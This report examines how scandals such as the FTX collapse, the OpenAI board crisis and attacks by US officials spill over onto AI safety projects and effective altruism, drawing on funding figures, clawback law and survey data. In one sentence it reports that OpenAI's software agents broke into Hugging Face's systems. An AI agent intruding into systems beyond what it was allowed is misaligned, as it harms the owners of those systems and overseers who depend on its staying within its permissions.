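# Reputational spillovers from scandals onto funded AI safety projects

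## The scandals, the projects and their funders

Reputational spillover occurs when outsiders treat a project differently because of the conduct of someone they associate with it. It became a problem for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had given or promised large sums to the field and professed a philosophy that many people in it share. Projects that had no part in FTX's fraud risked being held responsible for it. A boardroom fight at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and hostile campaigns by US officials have since created the same kind of risk.

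### The field and the communities around it

Coefficient Giving is one of the main funders of AI safety. Its chair, Cari Tuna, described the work it supports in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with a Stanford University centre on philanthropy. Some of the money pays for tests of what the most advanced AI systems can do, for instance in hacking or biological research. Some goes to safeguards, from methods that detect misbehaviour in AI systems to think tanks that work on policy. The rest brings new people into the field, which is also the purpose of most community projects. A community project is a venue, training programme, fellowship, forum or group that supports people working on AI safety. Its value depends on who agrees to take part, so a bad reputation probably hurts it sooner than it hurts a team that makes software.

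Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and community that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It developed in the late 2000s, and its founders included the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Its classic recommendation was to buy mosquito nets against malaria. In October 2022, weeks before FTX collapsed, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* reported that a growing number of members ranked threats to humanity's long-term future, including advanced AI, above nets and vitamin supplements. The movement also encouraged "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job to donate the earnings. Bankman-Fried often told journalists that he had gone into finance for that reason.

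The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, an online forum about clear reasoning. Its users debated the dangers of superhuman AI long before most universities or governments took an interest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the forum in 2009, had earlier co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California. MIT Technology Review counts the institute's early work among the sources of EA's ideas.

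People and money move freely among these circles. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, a call for grant applications from one of the field's larger funders, appeared on LessWrong. The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that the philanthropic adviser Tuna chairs has directed money to both AI safety and the EA community. But the circles overlap only partly. A large share of EA giving goes to global health, and many AI safety researchers work in universities, companies and government institutes without calling themselves effective altruists or rationalists.

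### Who pays

Good Ventures is the foundation of Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has given away more than $5 billion. It has no staff, so the couple rely on an adviser, Coefficient Giving, to find and assess grants. The adviser grew out of a partnership with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 as Open Philanthropy, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025.

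Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its AI safety funding to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. By autumn 2022 it had directed $260 million to work on risks from advanced AI, according to MIT Technology Review. AI companies now call on some of its grantees. When OpenAI's software agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside investigators. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that one was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

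The FTX Future Fund, which Bankman-Fried used to fund long-term causes, opened in February 2022 with a plan to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year, and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). About $20 million of the first $132 million, committed by June, went to AI projects, a smaller share than the fund's later fame suggests, and $34 million went to EA itself.

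A much larger figure comes from *The New York Times*, which counted more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organisations. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* breaks down this total. The AI developer Anthropic received $500 million, and the dozens of other organisations, many of them small safety groups, shared the rest. The total is therefore a poor measure of how far a typical AI safety project depended on FTX.

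Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is the other long-standing donor. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises panels of evaluators. Each evaluator estimates how much good further money would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The fund's giving rose from about $18 million in 2022 to $42 million in 2023, the year after FTX's money disappeared, based on the sum of the round totals in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. However, $9.6 million of the 2023 total came through a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants.

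### Who receives

Three recipients matter especially, because other projects depend on them or share a name with them.

Effective Ventures is a pair of charities, one British and one American, that served as the legal home for several EA projects. Until 2022 the British charity was called the Centre for Effective Altruism, which was also the name of one of its projects, so it was hard for newspaper readers to tell the two apart.

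The Centre for Effective Altruism, the project that kept the name, promotes the movement worldwide and runs its conferences and main online forum. Kahn reported that the FTX Future Fund granted it $13.9 million. It also receives smaller amounts of Tallinn's money, including $117,000 in the 2025 round.

Lightcone Infrastructure, in Berkeley, runs LessWrong and an event campus called Lighthaven. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.311 million for it in 2025. Lightcone is also the receiving charity for four other grants that the fund recommended that year, worth about $1.2 million together. One of them supports AI Lab Watch, which tracks what AI companies do about safety.

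The same list includes grants to a laboratory at Cornell University and a centre at the RAND Corporation, a large American policy institute. Few outsiders would connect either with Berkeley's rationalists, although the same donor funds them all.

### What happened, in order

- 11 November 2022: FTX filed for bankruptcy together with more than 130 affiliated companies, after customers had tried to withdraw $6 billion in three days, as Morris reported in *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO* (2022).
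- January to March 2023: The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading writer on AI risk, apologised for a racist email from the 1990s, and *TIME* published women's accounts of sexual harassment in EA circles and then a report that EA leaders had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried years earlier.
- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to EA, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the post within days.
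- 2024: Effective Ventures decided to sell Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that it had bought as a conference venue.
- October 2025: Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, described the EA and AI safety lobby as a traditional ally of the left that was angry over its lost influence, Fortune (2025) reported.
- November 2025: David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires and tied it to Bankman-Fried, according to Fortune (2025).
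- 27 February 2026: Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", in a statement that the forum post *Department of War* reproduces.
- September 2026: Top voices in the Trump administration made EA a target, as Scribner reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026).

The word "scandal" fits some of these events better than others. The FTX scandal involved crimes for which a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in 2023. The early 2023 reports concerned individuals' misconduct and leaders' judgement. OpenAI's directors used a power they legally held, and Effective Ventures broke no law by owning a manor house.

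The officials' attacks are political. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Hegseth spoke out after months of negotiation in which Anthropic had asked for two exceptions to the military's use of its model, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that in September the administration was running a campaign of pro-AI memes that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Forlini (2026) reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics call the campaign a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk.

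These differences matter to a funder because they call for different remedies. Checks on a donor can help a project avoid another donor like FTX. The trustees of Our World in Data, a research publisher, turned down $7.5 million from the Future Fund after due diligence. But vetting donors would not have stopped an official from objecting to Anthropic's terms of use.

### Spillover, received and imposed

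A bystander project is one that took no part in a scandal but may be judged by it. The association depends on what outsiders believe, and a denial may not change their minds. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as someone considered key to EA's early days, "although he now denies any link".

Losing a disgraced donor's money is a different harm from reputational spillover, though the two are easily confused. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had a $5 million grant from a Bankman-Fried family foundation. It received the first instalment in February 2022 and learned in November that the rest was on hold. Kahn's account mentions no source or reader who treated ProPublica differently as a result, so this was a financial loss. Many AI safety groups suffered the same kind of loss. The Future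 Fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022, and Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned grantees in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. It would have been spillover if a university had then refused to host one of those grantees because of the FTX connection. The two harms began in the same week and often affected the same organisations, which makes it hard to measure either one alone.

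Spillover runs in two directions, and a grant can raise the risk in both. Exposure received is the expected harm to a project from scandals that start elsewhere, calculated from the probability of each scandal multiplied by the damage it would do. For example, the Centre for Effective Altruism listed both "loss of major donors" and "Major PR/reputation loss" as risks in its filings with the British charity regulator. The FTX scandal caused the first and threatened to cause the second. The remedy listed for the reputational risk was more discussion of public relations in team meetings and on Slack.

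Exposure imposed is the harm a project can expect to cause others if it has a scandal. If Lightcone Infrastructure had a scandal, AI Lab Watch would have to explain why its grant money passes through Lightcone, even if its own work were faultless. That harm counts as exposure imposed for Lightcone and as exposure received for AI Lab Watch. A donor who supports both, as Tallinn does, should count it only once.

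Exposure imposed is easier to overlook than exposure received. A project with high exposure received has reason to worry, since it will lose partners and recruits. The harm from exposure imposed falls on people who never applied for the grant, and the applicant has little reason to mention them. A funder who judges each application only by what the applicant will achieve overlooks that harm.

A funder deciding on a grant faces two questions. The first is whether bystander projects in AI safety suffered after FTX, the OpenAI crisis and the political attacks, and by how much. The second is whether to count the risk that a project will be drawn into the next scandal or will start it. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. Past damage may have been slight even though a small chance of something far worse remains. The damage may also have been real but smaller than the good a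 funder gives up by turning away useful projects that might look bad in a newspaper.

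## How a scandal reaches a project that took no part in it

A scandal can reach a bystander project by at least eight routes:

- Money that a disgraced donor promised never arrives.
- The donor's bankruptcy estate demands past grants back.
- A regulator investigates.
- Partners keep their names away from the project.
- Recruits stay away.
- Staff lose trust in their leaders.
- Policymakers stop listening.
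- Funders raise their bar.

Lost grants and repayment demands are financial harms, while the withdrawal of partners, recruits and policymakers is reputational spillover. Regulators, staff and funders may act for both financial and reputational reasons. The distinction matters because cash reserves and a second donor protect a project against losing its first donor, but they won't bring back a university that no longer wants its logo on the project's conference.

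### Promised money and the funding bar

Grantees usually start spending before the last instalment arrives, for example by hiring people or signing a lease. If the donor collapses, they must quickly replace the money or make cuts. Some also return money they have already received. ProPublica, whose $5 million grant stopped after the first instalment, said in December 2022 that it would return the $1.6 million it had received, according to PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation*.

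The shortage then spreads to projects that the donor never funded. Grantees who lost their funding apply to the remaining funders at about the same time, so more applicants compete for the same budgets. A funder can then choose stronger applications and decline some that it would have accepted a month earlier. This raises the funding bar even if no one's reputation has changed. A funder may also set a higher bar for projects that could embarrass it, which is a reputational response. The applicant gets the same rejection letter in both cases, so a fall in grants after a scandal doesn't by itself show that anyone's reputation suffered.

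### Why an innocent charity can owe money back

When a company goes bankrupt, a trustee or new management gathers its remaining assets to repay the people it owes. These assets are called the bankruptcy estate, and a clawback adds to them by recovering money the company paid out earlier.

Under section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code (Title 11), a trustee may cancel a transfer that the debtor made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy if the transfer was actually or constructively fraudulent. A transfer is actually fraudulent if the debtor made it to hinder, delay or defraud the people it owed. It is constructively fraudulent, even without bad intent, if the debtor got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was in financial trouble, for instance because it was already insolvent or because the transfer made it so.

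Both grounds concern the donor's conduct and finances. The recipient's honesty matters only as part of a defence. A recipient who acted in good faith may keep the money to the extent that it gave the debtor something of value in exchange. A programmer who built software for FTX at a normal rate could therefore keep the fee. A charity that spent an FTX grant on research benefited the public but gave FTX nothing that its creditors could use. The rule rests on the principle that an insolvent company should not give away what it owes to others.

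FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, so the two-year look-back period began on 11 November 2020. Every payment the Future Fund made falls within that period, because the fund opened in February 2022. Trustees can also use state laws, some of which reach back as far as six years.

The US *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998* stops a bankruptcy trustee from recovering a gift to a charity on grounds of constructive fraud if the gift was no more than 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, or if a larger gift fitted the donor's usual pattern of giving. The Act did little for FTX's grantees because it covers only gifts from a "natural person", which excludes companies and foundations, and doesn't apply to actual fraud.

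Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and faced an FTX clawback suit over money Lightcone had already spent, thinks the law treats nonprofits badly. He argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that extending the 1998 protection to donations from companies and foundations would substantially improve it. Another commenter replied that this wouldn't help in a case like FTX, because of the exception for actual fraud, and that a generous rule would tempt the owners of a failing company to give its money to causes they favour. The commenter added that the charity at least got some good out of the money, while the victims got nothing. That seems to me the harder point to answer, though repaying the money is no easier for a small charity as a result.

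If a charity passed part of an FTX grant to a smaller group, the estate could pursue that group too, although the group might have extra defences. The process usually starts with a letter, and a lawsuit follows if the two sides don't settle. A recipient who ignores the suit will probably lose by default. *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* reported that people connected with FTX's AI grantees voiced fears of clawback soon after the collapse. The uncertainty lasted two years, because the estate had until November 2024 to sue, according to the forum post *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. Recipients whom it had already sued remained at risk after that date, as did those who had agreed to extend the deadline and possibly some outside the United States. One commenter in New Zealand was still waiting for a six-year limit to run out.

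### What the recipients did

The two Effective Ventures charities paid back everything they had received from FTX in 2022. *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023) puts the total at $26,786,503. Smaller figures also circulate because the two charities settled separately. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reports that the American charity paid about $22.54 million, in a deal that FTX took to a Delaware bankruptcy judge in November 2023. The British charity paid the remaining $4,246,503.

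The American charity had received about another $2.7 million in 2018 and 2019, outside the two-year period. A commenter on *Habryka's quick takes* who had read the court papers said that the estate dropped its claim to this older money in exchange for all of the 2022 money. The commenter thought the charity had most likely concluded that it had no workable defence. But the charity may have had a fair chance in court and paid more to settle because it thought a public fight over FTX's money would harm its reputation more than winning was worth.

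Robinson said that the settlement money came either from FTX originally or from donors who knew of and supported this use. New donations would not go to FTX's creditors. Without that assurance, a donor who had no objection to Effective Ventures might still have withheld donations.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human interests, received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors and that it would set the sum aside. By 2024 it had returned the grant, less legal and administrative expenses. ARC called its decision particularly straightforward because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, recommended a two-year grant to ARC, also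 of $1.25 million, but did not describe it as a replacement.

Stanford University promised to return all of the roughly $5.5 million it had received in FTX donations, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. Repayment is easiest for organisations with cash to spare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *IMPCO don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money*, argued that people who had already done the work a Future Fund grant paid for had no moral duty to return the money. If outsiders judge a group's character by whether it repays, a small group that has spent its grant on salaries will be judged badly mainly because it can't afford to.

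The estate told the court that suing many of the smaller groups that Effective Ventures had passed money to would be uneconomical. However, Molly noted in *FTX Examiner Report* that the estate had a second law firm working on small claims. One individual grantee waited for the deadline to pass and then gave the whole grant to global health and poverty charities.

### The British inquiry

The British charity in the Effective Ventures pair reported FTX's bankruptcy to its regulator, the Charity Commission, on 19 November 2022, and the Commission opened a statutory inquiry a month later. The Commission published its largely favourable report, *Charity Inquiry* (2024), on 22 May 2024. It found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's funds, and it found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the money from FTX.

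However, the Commission had grounds to investigate besides FTX's donations. One trustee was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, so it was not always clear whom they were acting for. The charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022, and it had no dedicated finance team until that year. Both trustees resigned during the inquiry. In February 2023 the charity also reported a past safeguarding incident that involved a former trustee. The incident had no connection to FTX, but the Commission extended the inquiry, which had begun with FTX's bankruptcy, to cover how the charity had handled it.

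Effective Ventures was therefore only partly a bystander, though some of its projects fit that description better. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and the careers service 80,000 Hours shared a legal parent with projects that had closer ties to FTX. That parent was under investigation for 17 months, regardless of what each project had done.

In a separate investigation commissioned by Effective Ventures, the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known of the fraud. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through tens of thousands of messages and documents. Robinson announced this result and a plan to turn the projects into independent organisations over one to two years. He wrote that the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralisation more apparent. A member of his team said the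 Commission had not encouraged the split.

Commenters on the announcement disagreed about how much reputation had to do with the split. One argued that trouble at any project could damage the others, and that Giving What We Can was especially sensitive because it appeals to the general public. Jeff Kaufman put more weight on legal and management problems, because projects with very different legal risks shared one entity and part-time trustees could not oversee them all. He doubted that the movement's bad name was much of a motive, since the largest departing projects openly kept their connection to effective altruism. Separate legal entities keep one project's debts from falling on another, but they reduce reputational spillover only if outsiders notice the separation.

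### Partners, recruits, staff and policymakers

A potential partner weighs what it would gain from working with a project against the trouble of explaining the connection to its board, its members or the press. If the gain is small, a slight chance of embarrassment can be enough to deter it. Some partners will continue the work but keep their names off the published report. Others will decline and say they are too busy, so the project can lose them without learning that the scandal was the reason.

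Lost recruits are even harder to count, because they never apply. People with good alternatives and no friends in the field are probably the first to stay away. The remaining applicants are more likely to belong to the field's social circle already, so a scandal can make a project more insular even if the number of applications doesn't fall.

People who are already involved may react differently. ERNOP (2026) summarises a study of volunteers' responses to unethical conduct by nonprofits. The perceived seriousness of the wrongdoing significantly affected volunteers' willingness to donate, but not their volunteering. If AI safety is similar, event attendance would not reveal a drop in willingness to donate.

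Loss of trust among staff can harm a project as much as reputational spillover can, though it falls outside the definition used here because staff are insiders. Many people join a cause partly because they trust its leaders' judgement. They may lose that trust when a donor those leaders praised turns out to be a criminal, even if the leaders knew nothing of the crime. Robinson acknowledged this when he wrote, alongside the Mintz result, that knowledge of criminal activity "isn't the only concern".

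A group connected to a scandal may lose access even to policymakers who think well of its work. Meeting the group gives their opponents something to criticize, and they can often get similar advice from someone without the connection. Evidence that the group's project is independent may reassure these policymakers, but it will do little to stop a hostile politician who wants to link the project to the scandal.

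### Spillovers in other industries

Researchers have measured spillovers most carefully among companies. Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve studied mutual funds after Skandia, a Swedish insurer, suffered three scandals in the early 2000s, one of them over cheap rental apartments for relatives of its top managers. Skandia's fund company had the same name and owner as the culprit but had done nothing wrong, yet customers withdrew their money from it. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Skandia scandal whose fault*, they also punished fund companies that belonged to other, innocent insurers and merely had the same type of owner as Skandia's.

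Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured such effects in the American chemical industry. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that hurt or killed someone, and followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations. For each accident, they calculated how far the other firms' share prices departed from their expected values over five days. An accident with an average number of injuries cost the responsible firm about 1.4% of its value, and cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.15%. If an employee died, the responsible firm lost a further 2.6% and the others a further 0.83%.

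In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Before Bhopal, an accident at one firm lowered the share prices of others in the same line of business by about 0.3% on average. In the five years after it, the average drop was about 1.1%. The disaster apparently led investors to see each small accident as a warning about the whole industry. Insurers reacted similarly. One broker said that Bhopal had given them "an excuse to say no", even to chemical businesses that posed no hazard to the public.

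From 1990 the spillover was negligible. The industry's trade association had just introduced Responsible Care, a programme of safety commitments, plant tours and outreach to local communities. Barnett and King tested whether the spillover had shrunk because memories of Bhopal had faded, and found no sign of it. Accidents at member firms now did less harm to the rest of the industry, but members were no better protected than other firms when an accident happened elsewhere. The programme probably reduced the spillover by informing people, since earlier studies had found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members.

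The 0.3% estimate rests on few accidents, because only about 4% of the observations date from before Bhopal. Share prices also reflect the cost of new regulation and insurance, not just opinion. Barnett and King excluded Bhopal itself because it was so extreme, so their averages describe the spillover from ordinary accidents rather than the extreme ones that concern a funder worried about tail risk.

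The effects have been larger in other industries. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study in which a recall by one drug company lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall.

Research on charity scandals mostly concerns the offender. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Post-Scandal Apologies From Nonprofit and Commercial Organizations* (Chapman, Hornsey and colleagues, 2022) describes moral disillusionment, a double standard in which the public punishes nonprofits more harshly than companies for the same transgression. This gives some reason to expect that a scandal at an AI safety nonprofit would do more damage than a similar scandal at a company. Neither this double standard nor the chemical industry's percentages show whether the extra anger also falls on other nonprofits.

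### Why outsiders link one organisation to another

The economist Jean Tirole's theory of collective reputation, which Barnett and King build on, starts from the fact that outsiders see individual conduct only imperfectly. They fill the gaps with what they know about the group. The less an audience can find out about a project, the more the group's reputation affects how they judge it. For example, the US government once charged all chemical producers for the clean-up of toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which firms had contributed to them.

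This suggests that the same scandal will harm an AI safety project more with some audiences than with others. A machine learning researcher can judge a group by its papers, but a legislator's assistant with an hour to prepare for a meeting will rely more on who funds the group and what newspapers call it. Unfamiliarity adds to the harm, since people tend to see a small mishap in a technology they don't understand as a sign of bigger ones to come.

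Similarity is the most general link between a scandal and an uninvolved project. In the chemical study, firms suffered more when the accident happened in their own narrow branch of the industry. Shared names and people make the link more visible. Effective Ventures' British charity, for example, once had the same name as the Centre for Effective Altruism. The two trustees with FTX roles connected Effective Ventures to the scandal more directly than any shared philosophy could.

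*Toward An Input Based Perspective On Categorization* tests a model in which investors react to a chemical accident by punishing other firms that use the same chemical, especially the heaviest users. Money from a disgraced donor may work in the same way, which suggests looking at how much of a project's budget came from that donor, as well as whether any did.

The Bhopal result suggests that timing also affects how much a scandal harms uninvolved projects. If AI safety resembles the chemical industry, a minor scandal soon after FTX collapsed would have harmed these projects more than the same scandal a year earlier. This is still a hypothesis, and testing it requires different evidence for each route by which a scandal can reach a project.

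| Route | Cause | Who bears the loss | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised money vanishes | Money | The donor's grantees and the people they would have hired | Grant agreements compared with payments received |
| An estate claws back grants | Money | Grantees, groups to which they passed money, and donors who help pay settlements | Court filings, settlements and charity accounts |
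| A regulator investigates | Both | The charity and every project in the same legal entity | Inquiry reports, legal bills and trustees' resignations |
| Partners keep their distance | Reputation | The project and the people the joint work would have helped | Partners' own accounts, and joint work that omits the project's name |
| Recruits stay away | Reputation | Projects that need people from outside their circle | Applications from newcomers before and after, compared with a similar field |
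| Staff lose trust | Both | The employer and the colleagues who stay | Anonymous surveys and reasons for resignation |
| Policymakers stop listening | Reputation | Policy groups, and the public if their advice was good | Meeting records and invitations to testify, before and after |
| Funders raise their bar | Both | Applicants just below the new bar, including those who never took the donor's money | Rejection rates for equally strong projects with and without links to the scandal |

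## What the FTX collapse did to effective altruism's name

How much the FTX collapse could hurt the reputations of AI safety projects through effective altruism depends on how much it damaged the movement's own reputation. The evidence seems mixed. Surveys showed little sign that opinion outside the movement had changed, but over the same months new pledges and donor numbers fell and the movement's newsletter began to lose subscribers.

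Most of the surveys come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to the movement. It ran the first one with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Neither organisation is neutral, though they published unflattering answers as well as reassuring ones.

### What members thought

Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports on a survey of 1,312 members of the movement in December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy. Their average satisfaction with the EA community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they recalled it being at the start of November. The median was 7, down from a recalled 8.

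Among members of the effective altruism (EA) movement surveyed after the FTX collapse, about 31% had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders, and 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. New concerns about the organisations that run the movement (58%) and about its community and norms (55%) were more common than new concerns about its principles (25%). The 38% matters most to anyone who shares the EA name, because these people still belonged to the movement and cared enough to answer its survey, but had become wary of being publicly associated with it.

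Rethink Priorities called the fall in satisfaction significant but small. Ben West, then CEA's interim managing director, took a similar view in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), where he put the drop at 0.5 to 1 point. Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that members of a voluntary community rarely rate it below 7, since unhappy people leave, so half a point is a sizable part of the range people use.

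Another commenter on West's summary compared each person's two scores, and the results support those readers. Of the 951 people who gave both a "before" and an "after" score, 43% gave a lower score for after the crisis, 53% gave the same score and 4% gave a higher one. Among those whose scores fell, two-thirds dropped one point, 22% dropped two, and the rest dropped three to five. The average of 0.54 therefore doesn't show that most members felt no different while a large minority dropped about one and a half points each.

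The commenter also calculated the "probability of superiority", an estimate of how many people, if they had to choose, would say they had been happier before. Adding the share whose score fell (42.7%) to half the share whose score stayed the same (26.6% after halving) gives 69.3%, where 50% would mean no change. This is a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

Most of the 951 "before" scores must be recollections, because only 300 of the 1,312 respondents had completed the annual EA survey before they answered the FTX questions. A year later, a group of the same respondents recalled their satisfaction just after the collapse as 6.9, although they had given 7.4 at the time. That 0.5-point error is as large as the reported drop in satisfaction. The annual survey provides a better check because it was already open when FTX failed. Rethink Priorities compared early and late answers and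 found that satisfaction fell after the crisis among people at every level of involvement.

The sample is also skewed toward highly involved members, who are more likely to answer such surveys. People badly hurt by the crisis may have been more eager to respond, or may already have left the movement, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which. The survey closed on 1 January 2023, before the further scandals of that winter.

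The more weight respondents gave to long-term risks, including AI, the less they agreed that they would now avoid associating with EA, and the less concerned they were overall. Members who cared most about global poverty and mental health reacted more strongly. This is somewhat reassuring for AI safety projects that recruit within the movement, but it doesn't help projects that recruit outside it.

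The same researchers asked again between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, against 6.99 a year earlier, and trust in CEA and in Open Philanthropy had slipped a little further. Only 398 people took part. This time the survey also covered what members had done:

- 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas.
- 15% had stopped promoting EA for a time, and 6% for good.
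- 4% had stopped working on any EA project.
- 3% had stopped donating to EA projects.

Far more people stopped using the label than stopped doing the work. These figures probably understate the losses, since people who had left altogether were unlikely to respond. FTX was only one of several grievances. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 13% named FTX as a very important one, while 22% named the way the movement chooses its causes.

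Average satisfaction was 7.11 in the 2024 annual survey, compared with 7.26 in 2020 and 7.16 in *EA Survey 2022*, which mixes answers from before and after the collapse. On this measure, the community had almost recovered within two years. Part of the recovery may come from turnover, since people who joined in 2024 averaged 7.55 and those who joined before 2010 averaged 6.25. New members can therefore raise the average without any older member changing their mind.

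### What students and the public thought

Interviewers spoke to students on university campuses between November 2022 and February 2023, when FTX was constantly in the news. According to West, 233 of the students had heard of effective altruism, and 13 of those (5.6%) brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023, organisers of university EA groups rated their worry about how their campus saw them at 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

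The student figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interviewers asked what students thought effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. A student who thought less of the movement because of the fraud could answer both questions fully without mentioning the fraud. One commenter suggested asking instead whether people had any concerns about EA.

Surveys of the American public before and after the collapse had similar results. About 99% of people who knew of EA did not mention FTX, and attitudes among those who knew of EA may have improved. But people who knew of both EA and FTX thought much less of EA, by about 1.5 standard deviations, though this estimate is very uncertain.

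Rethink Priorities has since tracked opinion through Pulse, a large survey of US adults. *Pulse 2024* found that in the first wave, from July to September 2024, 51% of those who clearly knew what EA was viewed it positively and 38% negatively. All nine respondents who alluded to FTX when explaining what EA meant had a negative view, and they gave more than half of the negative answers.

The second wave ran from February to April 2025 with about 5,600 respondents, whose answers Rethink Priorities weighted to match the adult population. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but that figure is unreliable because 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. They therefore asked people to explain EA in their own words and marked the explanations by a loose and a strict standard. The share of adults who knew what EA was came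 to 1–2% by the loose standard and about 1% or slightly less by the strict one.

Of those who knew of EA, 65–70% viewed it positively and 20–28% negatively, depending on the test used. People who had also heard of FTX rated EA lower than those who had not. Their average was 4.4 against 5.6 under the strict test, and 4.5 against 5.5 under the loose test. Differences that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .008 and p = .01).

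The gap doesn't establish that FTX lowered anyone's opinion by 1.2 points. People who have heard of a failed cryptocurrency exchange probably follow the news more closely than others and may differ in their views of technology and wealth. The strict test also accepted an explanation that referred to Bankman-Fried as proof of knowing what EA is, so people who knew of the movement only through the fraud could enter the sample. Still, FTX very likely accounts for some of the gap, since it appeared in both the 2023 and 2025 surveys and the nine respondents in 2024 mentioned the connection unprompted.

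Public memory of the scandal was already fading. Between the two survey waves, recognition of FTX fell from 19% to 16% and of Bankman-Fried from 22% to 20%, while recognition of OpenAI rose to 62%. Few people recognised the movement's own thinkers, and William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom were recognised about as often as a person the researchers had invented.

The researchers also read a short description of EA's ideas to people who had never heard of it. Of these, 57% liked the ideas, 36% were neutral and 7% disliked them. Approval was slightly lower than in 2024, and the drop was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less formal education. Rethink Priorities found 50% of Republicans favourable, compared with 67% of Democrats. FTX is unlikely to have caused the drop, since these people had never heard of EA. All these surveys predate the Trump administration's attacks on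 EA in September 2026.

### What people did

In October 2023, *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, a post by AnonymousEAForumAccount on the Effective Altruism Forum, gathered the movement's public statistics. It argued that CEA and the survey researchers had understated the damage, and that the 38% who were now warier of associating with EA had received far too little attention.

The steepest fall was in new Giving What We Can pledges, which are lifelong promises to give at least 10% of income. The rate of new pledges was about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022. The EA newsletter gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse, then lost 153 a month from December 2022 to September 2023.

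EA Funds, which passes donations on to charities and projects, had fewer donors in December 2022 than in December 2021. This was its first year-on-year drop in monthly donors, and it came in the first full month after the bankruptcy. The usual increase in donors from November to December also shrank, from an average of 36% in the previous five years to 6% in 2022. By September 2023, the number of donors was about 20% lower than a year before.

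The number of logged-in monthly users on the movement's forum stopped growing. It was 143% higher in October 2022 than a year earlier, but the same in August 2023 as in August 2022. Traffic to the main website nearly doubled in the month of the bankruptcy, presumably because many people wanted to read about the philosophy of a man accused of fraud. Google's lists of related searches also suggest this. In early 2022, one of the 19 most common searches related to effective altruism was clearly negative. In the summer of 2023, eight were, including "effective altruism cult".

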